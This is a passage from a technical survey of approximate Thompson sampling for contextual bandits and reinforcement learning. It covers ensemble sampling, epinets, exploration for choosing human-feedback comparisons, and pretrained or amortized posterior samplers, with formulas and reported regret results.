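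The bonus itself may be part of the reason. Anand and Liaw's printed formula favours models that predict a high reward for the action the agent took, whereas the original formula uses the highest reward the model predicts for any action. If their code follows the printed formula, the bonus does little to encourage exploration. They also tested a smoothed version that uses the highest predicted reward, and it did no better overall.

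Some shortcuts failed badly even on linear problems. One variant estimates gradients from batches and corrects them with an occasional full pass over the data. Its regret was 73 with 20 weights but 19,237 with 40, compared with 129 for the plain chain with 40 weights.

For neural networks, Anand and Liaw ran only the plain Langevin chain, because the more accurate samplers needed too much computation. They tested it on six classification datasets, with five runs on each and 100 training steps per round. The table shows the average regret.

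| Dataset | Langevin | Langevin with bonus | Epsilon-greedy network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2,457 | 3,505 | 2,658 |
| Covertype | 7,594 | 7,568 | 4,629 |
| Magic Telescope | 2,220 | 2,198 | 2,005 |
| Mushroom | 351 | 435 | 154 |
| Shuttle | 210 | 214 | 372 |
| MNIST | 1,706 | 2,882 | 1,905 |

The bonus reduced regret by 1% or less on two datasets and increased it on the other four, including by 43% on Adult and 69% on MNIST. Those two increases are uncertain because regret varied widely between runs with the bonus, with a standard deviation of 2,258 on Adult.

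Anand and Liaw suggest that noise from training on random batches already makes the network explore, so extra optimism pushes it towards implausible weights. That would also help explain why an epsilon-greedy network beat the Langevin chain on three of the six datasets. But the comparison can't separate the effect of the bonus from the effect of poor samples, because accurate sampling took too much computation for the networks. Classification datasets are also a weak test of exploration, as the 2018 comparison had already shown.

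## Ensembles, epinets and samplers trained in advance

Thompson sampling uses a network's weights only to predict rewards, so an agent can draw a random prediction function directly and act on it, instead of approximating the posterior over weights with a Gaussian or a Markov chain. It can train several randomized networks and pick one at random each round, or give a single network a random input. It can also use a sampler trained in advance on simulated problems.

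### Ensemble sampling

Lu and Van Roy (2017), in *Ensemble Sampling*, start with $M$ models drawn from the prior. In every round the agent then does the following:

1. It picks one of the $M$ models, each with equal probability.
2. It takes the action that is best under that model.
3. It observes the reward $r$.
4. It updates all $M$ models, but model $m$ learns from $r+w_m$, where $w_m$ is fresh Gaussian noise with the same variance as the reward noise.

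For linear rewards, the update keeps model $m$ at the $\nu$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_s\big(r_s+w_{s,m}-x_s^\top\nu\big)^2+(\nu-\theta_{0,m})^\top\Lambda_0\,(\nu-\theta_{0,m}),$$

where $\theta_{0,m}$ is the model's starting value. Each model therefore fits slightly different data and stays close to a different starting point.

An example with one weight shows why this reproduces the posterior. Let the prior be a standard normal and the noise variance 1, and suppose the agent has tried an action with feature 1 $n$ times. Model $m$ is then

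$$\frac{\theta_{0,m}+\sum_s(r_s+w_{s,m})}{n+1}.$$

Its average over the random start and the added noise is $\sum_s r_s/(n+1)$, which is the posterior mean. The numerator contains $n+1$ independent random numbers of variance 1, so the variance is $(n+1)/(n+1)^2=1/(n+1)$, which is the posterior variance. Without the added noise, only the start would be random, and the variance would be $1/(n+1)^2$. After 99 tries, the standard deviation across models would then be 0.01 instead of 0.1.

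This holds exactly only when the actions are fixed in advance. In a bandit, the models determine the actions, which causes the same error as when a linear agent reuses one random draw. The ensemble also keeps picking from the same $M$ models, while Thompson sampling draws a new one every round.

With a neural network, each member takes a few gradient steps on its own noisy rewards, regularised towards its own starting weights. Ten copies of the neural bandit's network are manageable, with 77,020 parameters in total, but ten copies of a language model are usually a burden.

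### How many models

Suppose the agent knows that one action has a mean reward of 0.5, and its belief about another action's mean reward is a standard normal. Exact Thompson sampling tries the unknown action with probability 31%. An ensemble tries it only if some member starts with a value above 0.5. With ten members there is a 2.5% chance that none does, in which case the agent never tries the action. With 30 members the chance is about one in 60,000.

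An ensemble needs more members when actions have $d$ features. Its $M$ models can disagree in at most $M-1$ directions, so if $M$ is no larger than $d$, they all agree along some direction, whether or not the data support that agreement.

Lu and Van Roy published a regret bound under which the ensemble had to grow only logarithmically with $T$. Five years later, Qin, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling*, found a mistake in the proof. It compares the ensemble with the actions that Thompson sampling would take given the ensemble's history. Thompson sampling running alone would have collected a different history, so the regret of those hypothetical actions is not its regret. Qin and colleagues, who include both of the original authors, replaced the result with a Bayesian bound for linear rewards:

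$$BR(T)\le\iota\sqrt{dTH^*}+\eta\,T\sqrt{\frac{K\ln(6TM)}{M}}.$$

The numbers $\iota$ and $\eta$ depend on the size of the rewards and the noise. The square-root term is the bound for exact Thompson sampling, and the term with $M$ is added because the ensemble is finite. Making the added term as small as the square-root term takes about $KT/d$ models, ignoring logarithms. For 1,000 actions, 100 features and 50,000 rounds, that is 500,000 models, ten times as many as exact Thompson sampling would draw in the whole run.

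Later proofs need far smaller ensembles. *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits* (2023) shows that an ensemble of order $d\ln T$ is enough for regret of order $(d\ln T)^{5/2}\sqrt T$. In the same example, that is about 1,100 models before constants, but the regret bound is above eight billion, although regret can't exceed 50,000 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* (2026) lowers the regret bound to order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ with the same ensemble size, which matches the guarantee for the widened form of linear Thompson sampling. *Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles* (September 2026) reduces the ensemble to order $d\ln d+d\ln\ln T$, or about 700 models before constants, and the ensemble can't be smaller than order $d$.

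Ensemble++, the method of Li and colleagues, keeps one average model and $M$ random offsets, and acts on the average plus a random mixture of all the offsets. A few offsets can therefore yield an unlimited number of different models. Their theorem has a leading constant of 320, so with 100 features, 50,000 rounds and a 1% chance of failure it requires about 470,000 offsets. In their simulation with 50 features and 10,000 actions, however, eight offsets nearly matched exact Thompson sampling. The number needed in practice grew in proportion to the number of features $d$, as the theory predicts, and hardly depended on the number of actions.

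Small ensembles of neural networks also do better than the theory suggests. In *Provable Anytime Ensemble Sampling Algorithms in Nonlinear Contextual Bandits*, an ensemble of 10 networks had a regret of 1,075 ± 54 over 10,000 rounds of a quadratic problem, compared with 1,018 ± 34 for an ensemble of 10,000 networks and 1,187 for the best rival method. The test problems had 50 actions with 20 features each, so they give little evidence about problems where a single rare action is much better than the rest.

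### Fixed random prior functions

Many ensembles use neither the added noise nor the pull towards a random start. Their members differ only in their initial weights, and all are trained to fit the same rewards with their weights pulled towards zero. For a linear model this training problem has one solution, so all the members become identical and the agent acts greedily. In the example above, every member would predict 0 for the unknown action and 0.5 for the known one. A neural network has many solutions, so some disagreement remains, but nothing in the training makes it large for actions the agent has never tried. In the experiments of *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks*, such an ensemble behaved much like a single network on tasks that require exploration.

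The remedy is to give each member a fixed random function that training never changes:

$$f_m(x)=g_m(x)+\beta\,p_m(x).$$

Here $p_m$ is a network with random weights, $g_m$ is the network that the agent trains, and $\beta$ is the prior scale. For actions with plenty of data, $g_m$ learns to cancel $p_m$, so the members make similar predictions. Their predictions still differ for an action unlike any the agent has tried, because $g_m$ has not been trained to cancel $p_m$ there.

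In a linear model, this is the same as pulling each member towards its random start. If $\nu=\theta_{0,m}+\varphi$, where $\theta_{0,m}$ is fixed and training pulls $\varphi$ towards zero, then the penalty on $\varphi$ is exactly the penalty on $\nu-\theta_{0,m}$ in Lu and Van Roy's formula. For a neural network the two methods differ, and the fixed function has the practical advantage that long training can't remove it.

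### Epinets

An epinet is a small network that an agent adds to a single ordinary network to supply this disagreement. Ian Osband and colleagues at DeepMind proposed it in 2021. The agent draws a list $z$ of independent standard normal numbers, called the epistemic index, and predicts

$$f(x,z)=\mu(x)+\sigma^L\big(\phi(x),z\big)+\sigma^P(x,z).$$

The base network $\mu$ is an ordinary network, and $\phi(x)$ is a vector of features from inside it, such as the outputs of its last hidden layer. The learnable part $\sigma^L$ is a small network that receives $\phi(x)$ and $z$, produces one vector for each output, and takes the dot product of each vector with $z$. The prior part $\sigma^P$ mixes several fixed random networks, one for each entry of $z$.

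In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one $z$, uses it to compute $f(x,z)$ for every action, and picks the action with the best prediction. All 1,000 predictions in the neural bandit then come from one hypothesis, as they would with one draw of the weights. In the DeepMind experiments, drawing $z$ requires only eight random numbers, compared with 7,702 for the full set of weights.

Training minimises the prediction error averaged over $z$:

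$$\mathbb E_z\Big[\sum_s\ell\big(f(x_s,z),\,r_s\big)\Big]+\lambda\|\theta\|^2,$$

where $\ell$ is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the observed reward, and $\theta$ is the list of trainable weights. After each step, the agent takes one gradient step with 128 past observations and five values of $z$. A prediction that changes with $z$ is wrong for some values of $z$, so training removes the variation for actions with data and leaves it elsewhere. The gradients from the epinet do not flow back into the features, so its training doesn't disturb the base network through them.

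This loss uses the observed rewards without added noise. In the one-weight example, omitting the noise made the models ten times too certain after 99 tries. The effect is small if rewards are nearly deterministic, but a problem with very noisy rewards would probably require adding the noise.

### Results on the neural bandit

The 2023 experiments compared six methods on the neural bandit: an epinet, a single network, ensembles with and without prior functions, dropout (which switches off random units) and a hypermodel (which turns a random input into the weights of a network). The epinet had the lowest total regret and was ahead at every stage of learning. It outperformed the large ensembles with orders of magnitude less computation.

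The epinet needs far fewer parameters than a large ensemble. It had two hidden layers of 15 units. If it takes only the 50 outputs of the base network's last hidden layer as input, it adds 1,381 learnable parameters to the base network's 7,702. An ensemble of 100 base networks would have 770,200. Anyone can repeat all the paper's experiments on ordinary cloud machines for less than $10.

The result has two weaknesses as evidence about other problems. The group that developed the epinet ran the test and drew the epinet's fixed networks from the same distribution that generates the true reward network. This is legitimate in the neural bandit, where the agent is supposed to know the prior, but someone modelling patients has no such distribution. The comparison also lacks an exact Thompson sampling agent, because nobody can run one. It therefore shows which approximation was best but not how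 much regret came from approximating.

### Decisions with delayed consequences

In reinforcement learning, an action affects which choices come later, so the agent needs to estimate an action's value, meaning the total reward that follows it. A common method trains a network to predict the value of each action in the current state $s$. The DeepMind team gave this network an epistemic index and trained it with the loss

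$$\Big(f(s,z)_a-r-\gamma\max_{a'}\bar f(s',z)_{a'}\Big)^2,$$

where $s'$ is the next state, $\gamma=0.99$ discounts later rewards slightly, and $\bar f$ is an older copy of the network that keeps the training stable. The same $z$ appears on both sides, so each $z$ has its own consistent account of what every state is worth.

The agent draws $z$ at the start of an episode and keeps it until the episode ends. The test task Deep Sea shows why. A diver starts at the top left of a grid and moves down one row at each step, either to the left or to the right. Each move right carries a small penalty, and only a diver who goes right every time reaches the treasure. With 30 rows, random moves succeed about once in a billion attempts. If some $z$ makes the far corner look valuable, a diver who keeps that $z$ will go all the way there, while one who drew a new $z$ at every step would usually change course.

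On a collection of small tasks that each test a particular ability, the epinet performed about as well as large ensembles with prior functions, again with far less computation. The methods differed most on Deep Sea, where only the epinet and the ensembles with prior functions consistently solved the large versions. The hypermodel solved the easier ones, while dropout and the ensemble without prior functions did little better than a single network.

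### Prior scale and outside tests

The size of the fixed random functions determines how much the agent explores. With a prior standard deviation of 1, the agent in the earlier example tries the unknown action 31% of the time when the known action's reward is 0.5. If rewards were measured in units a tenth the size, the known reward would become 5 and, with the same prior, the chance would fall to one in 3.5 million. With units ten times larger, the known reward would become 0.05 and the chance would be 48%.

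A prior scale that suits one task can therefore fail on another. For the reinforcement learning tasks, the DeepMind team had each agent take random actions for 100 steps and used the data to rescale the prior functions. Even so, the epinet was less robust than the other methods to changes in the scale of the rewards, and the team had seen similar sensitivity in prediction problems. In the real world, 100 random actions may be too many for an agent to take, and they may never reveal how large the best rewards are.

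In the main outside test, Li and colleagues found that the epinet did worse than their own method, Ensemble++. In a quadratic problem with 100 features and 1,000 actions, Ensemble++ soon had low regret, while regret for the epinet and for an ensemble with prior functions grew in proportion to time. Ensemble++ also had the better trade-off between regret and number of parameters in their version of the neural bandit. But Li and colleagues were promoting their own method, as the DeepMind team had been, and each group's method did best in its own test. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by a different group, uses an epinet to learn cautious policies from a fixed dataset. Its agent does not explore, so the paper shows that outsiders can make the architecture useful but does not test whether it helps exploration.

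### Choosing which answers people compare

Companies tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People see two answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer, a reward model learns to predict those preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers with high predicted reward. Each comparison takes a person's time, so it matters which pairs people see.

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) used double Thompson sampling to choose which pairs of answers to compare. For each prompt, Google's small Gemini Nano model wrote 100 candidate answers. The agent drew one reward model and took the answer it scored highest, then drew further reward models until one scored a different answer highest. After 30 failed attempts, it picked the second answer at random. The reward models came from an ensemble of ten small networks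 that read the final-layer output of the frozen language model and were trained with a penalty for moving away from their starting weights. The DeepMind team calls any network with a random index an epistemic neural network, which includes this ensemble, but it was not an epinet.

They compared double Thompson sampling with three alternatives. Passive exploration showed two random answers, Boltzmann exploration favoured answers with a high predicted reward and ignored uncertainty, and infomax chose the pair whose outcome the ensemble members disagreed about most. Double Thompson sampling did best, needing about a tenth as many comparisons to match the quality that passive exploration reached after 30,000. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind, perhaps because it kept gathering information about answers that were clearly not the best.

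The ensemble and a single reward model predicted individual preferences about equally well, but the ensemble was much better at joint predictions, which fits the pattern from the neural bandit. However, a reward model based on the larger Gemini Pro simulated the human raters, with enough randomness that it would give the same answer to a repeated question about 62% of the time. Real raters may differ from it in ways that affect these results.

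Later in 2024, *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* also applied Thompson sampling to this problem and noted that sampling from a posterior over reward models is intractable for nearly all reward models of that size. Under its approach, the agent should act on a sampled reward model when answers go to real users, where bad ones do harm, but can choose whatever is most informative when they go to hired annotators, where bad ones do no harm.

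The largest experiment so far follows the second approach and doesn't use Thompson sampling. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) tuned a Gemma language model with 9 billion parameters. Their reward model had 100 fixed random networks and 100 trained ones, which added less than 5% to its size. For each prompt the language model wrote 16 answers, and the agent chose the pair for which the 100 predictions of the outcome varied most. This is the infomax rule, which had performed worse than double Thompson sampling two years earlier. The paper doesn't compare the two. One possible reason for the change is that the language model now improved as feedback arrived, so it wrote fewer poor answers to waste questions on.

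With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the new method matched ordinary training on 200,000. Exploration explains only part of this gain of more than ten times, because updating the language model continually, instead of once at the end, also helped a great deal. The projected gain of 1,000 times at a million comparisons comes from extending two fitted curves well beyond the data, since the experiments stopped at 200,000 prompts. The raters were again simulated, this time by a model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

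### Learning to choose from simulated problems

All the methods above start learning when the real problem begins. If the agent can simulate problems from its prior, it can do much of the work in advance. It draws $\theta$ from the prior, simulates a history $H$, notes the best action $a^*$ under $\theta$, and trains a network $q$ to predict $a^*$ from $H$. The average loss splits into two parts:

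$$\mathbb E\big[-\ln q(a^*\mid H)\big]=\mathbb E\big[\text{entropy of }P(a^*\mid H)\big]+\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(a^*\mid H),\,q(\cdot\mid H)\big)\big].$$

The entropy doesn't depend on $q$, so the loss is lowest when $q$ gives each action exactly its posterior probability of being best. Drawing an action from $q$ is then Thompson sampling, by probability matching, without drawing a $\theta$ from a posterior. *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, in this way. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes the trained network as implicitly building a posterior over tasks, sampling a task from it, and following the best policy for that task. The network need not carry out these steps internally, as long as its output probabilities match those the steps would produce.

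A sampler with a small training loss can still have high regret, because $\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)$ barely penalises it for taking a bad action too often. If the network assigns 1% probability to an action whose posterior probability of being best is one in a million, the loss for that history rises by only 0.01.

*Amortized Thompson Sampling and Efficient Information-Directed Sampling for Simulator-Based Design* (Kobiela and Gutmann, October 2026) applied the idea to laboratory experiments. One simulator uses 22 linked differential equations to predict how much fluorescent protein a modified bacterium makes. The action is how strongly to switch on the gene, and three biological constants are unknown. Kobiela and Gutmann trained one network to find the best action for any given constants, and others to sample plausible constants, or the best action directly, given the results so far. The training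 therefore covers both posterior sampling and the search for the best action, which is itself hard when actions are continuous.

Over four experiments, averaged across 1,000 simulated laboratories, Thompson sampling with these networks had a total regret of 1.31, against 6.11 for random actions. The networks also make it quick to estimate how informative an action would be, which let Kobiela and Gutmann use information-directed sampling and reduce the total to 0.88. Choosing actions purely for information, with a search over all possible actions, had a total regret of 6.62, worse than random, but its final recommendation was better than Thompson sampling's. The method needs a separate set of networks for each round, so the user must fix the number of rounds beforehand, and these tests had only four, far fewer than 50,000.

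### Generating the missing outcomes

An agent can also treat its uncertainty as missing data. A doctor who knew how every patient would do on both treatments would have nothing left to learn about which is better. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) proposes an agent that samples the unknown outcomes and takes the action that is best in the completed data.

Treatment B has cured 1 of 2 patients. With a uniform prior on its recovery rate, the chance that the next patient recovers after $s$ successes and $f$ failures is $(s+1)/(s+f+2)$, here 1/2. If the computer generates a recovery, the chance for the next imaginary patient becomes 3/5, and after a second recovery it becomes 4/6. Over thousands of imaginary patients, the share of recoveries settles at a value that differs from run to run. These values follow the distribution Beta(2,2), which is the exact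 posterior for B's recovery rate. The program only has to predict the next outcome, but it must do so for many patients, with each prediction taking account of the earlier ones. Generating a single imaginary patient per treatment would repeat the mistake of drawing a plausible outcome instead of a plausible recovery rate.

The method is attractive because people know how to train a network well to predict the next item in a sequence. Kelly Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) extended it to contextual bandits in *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data*. Their example is a news site that has new articles every day and uses the text of articles from earlier days to learn how readers respond. With a perfect sequence model, the total regret is at most $\sqrt{\tfrac12KHT}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the best policy's choices. This bound has the same form as Russo and Van Roy's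 for exact Thompson sampling. With an imperfect model, the bound gets worse by an amount that depends only on the model's prediction loss on earlier tasks, which the designer can measure before using the model.

Filling in the whole table for the neural bandit would require generating nearly 50 million outcomes before every step, so in practice the table would have to be shorter, which adds error. The 2025 method also models each action separately, given its description, so it would ignore what one action's result reveals about others through the shared network.

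Prior-data fitted networks, such as TabPFN, are existing sequence predictors that train on a huge number of artificial tables and then predict the missing entries of a new table in one pass. They give a marginal prediction for one outcome, which mixes noise with uncertainty about the average reward. Separating the two takes a sequence of predictions, and *PFN-TS* (2026) notes that this is too slow when an agent needs a fresh draw for each action in each round. Its method reduces the computation by storing and reusing the network's internal representation of the history.

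A pretrained model can also supply only the prior. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, 2026) uses a diffusion model, a type of model often used to generate images, to describe how the parameters of many actions are related. For 1,000 actions with 100 parameters each, a full covariance matrix has ten billion entries, while the diffusion version needs roughly ten million.

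### Fine-tuning a language model towards the best action

For some problems the posterior is manageable and the search for the best action is not. There are 20 kinds of amino acid, so proteins of length 100 have about $10^{130}$ possible sequences, and no agent can compare them all under a drawn reward function. Menet, Terzić and colleagues (2025), in *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, have a language model propose sequences and adjust it so that it proposes each sequence $x$ with roughly the probability that $x$ is the best. Their method, ToSFiT, models the rewards as linear in a fixed list of features, so the posterior mean $\mu_x$ and standard deviation $\sigma_x$ have exact formulas. It then trains the language model's distribution $\pi$ to maximise

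$$\mathbb E_{x\sim\pi}\Big[\mu_x+\sigma_x\sqrt{-2\ln\pi_x}\Big].$$

The square root is a bonus for uncertain sequences, and it is larger for those the model seldom proposes. Suppose one action has a known reward of 0.6 and another has a mean reward of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The formula is greatest when $\pi$ gives the uncertain action a probability of 44%, while Thompson sampling gives it 31%. So even a perfect optimiser explores somewhat more than exact Thompson sampling.

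Menet and colleagues prove a regret bound with two parts. One part is of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithms, when the rewards depend on a fixed number of features. The other is the sum, over all rounds, of how far the language model falls short of the maximum of the formula. If this shortfall stays constant, the second part grows in proportion to $T$. They therefore start from a pretrained model, which already proposes sensible sequences, and change it cautiously. They tested ToSFiT on improving answers to customer questions, finding heat-stable proteins and designing quantum circuits. It did as well as or better than the other methods they tried, both for the same number of evaluations and for the same amount of computation.

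### Training cost and trust

Training in advance doesn't get around the hardness results. A trained network is itself a fast algorithm, and if one of moderate size could give Thompson sampling's choice for every seating history, every problem in NP would have small circuits. Complexity theorists consider that almost as unlikely as P = NP. A trained sampler can still work well on histories that were common in its training.

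Training problems for the neural bandit are easy to produce. Drawing a million random networks and finding the best of 1,000 actions under each takes about eight seconds at a trillion multiplications a second. It is harder to train a network to learn how a history of up to 50,000 rewards changes each action's probability of being the best. The training histories should also resemble those the agent will produce, but the agent's choices depend on the trained sampler. Kobiela and Gutmann handle this by training one round at a time and using the earlier networks to choose half of the actions in the simulated histories.

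When the real problem is not one that the simulator would produce, two things can go wrong. The prior may be wrong, which would mislead an exact posterior sampler too, and the network may not compute the posterior for an unfamiliar history, even under the prior it was trained on. *Pre-trained Tabular Foundation Models as Versatile Summary Networks for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) notes that TabPFN's behaviour depends on how well its artificial training tables match the task, and that the design of such networks doesn't guarantee that more data will lead them to the right answer on every new kind of task.

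On simulated problems, the designer knows the best action and can check the sampler directly. Among all the cases in which the sampler gives an action a 30% chance of being best, that action should be best 30% of the time. This check isn't possible on a real problem when nobody knows the best action.
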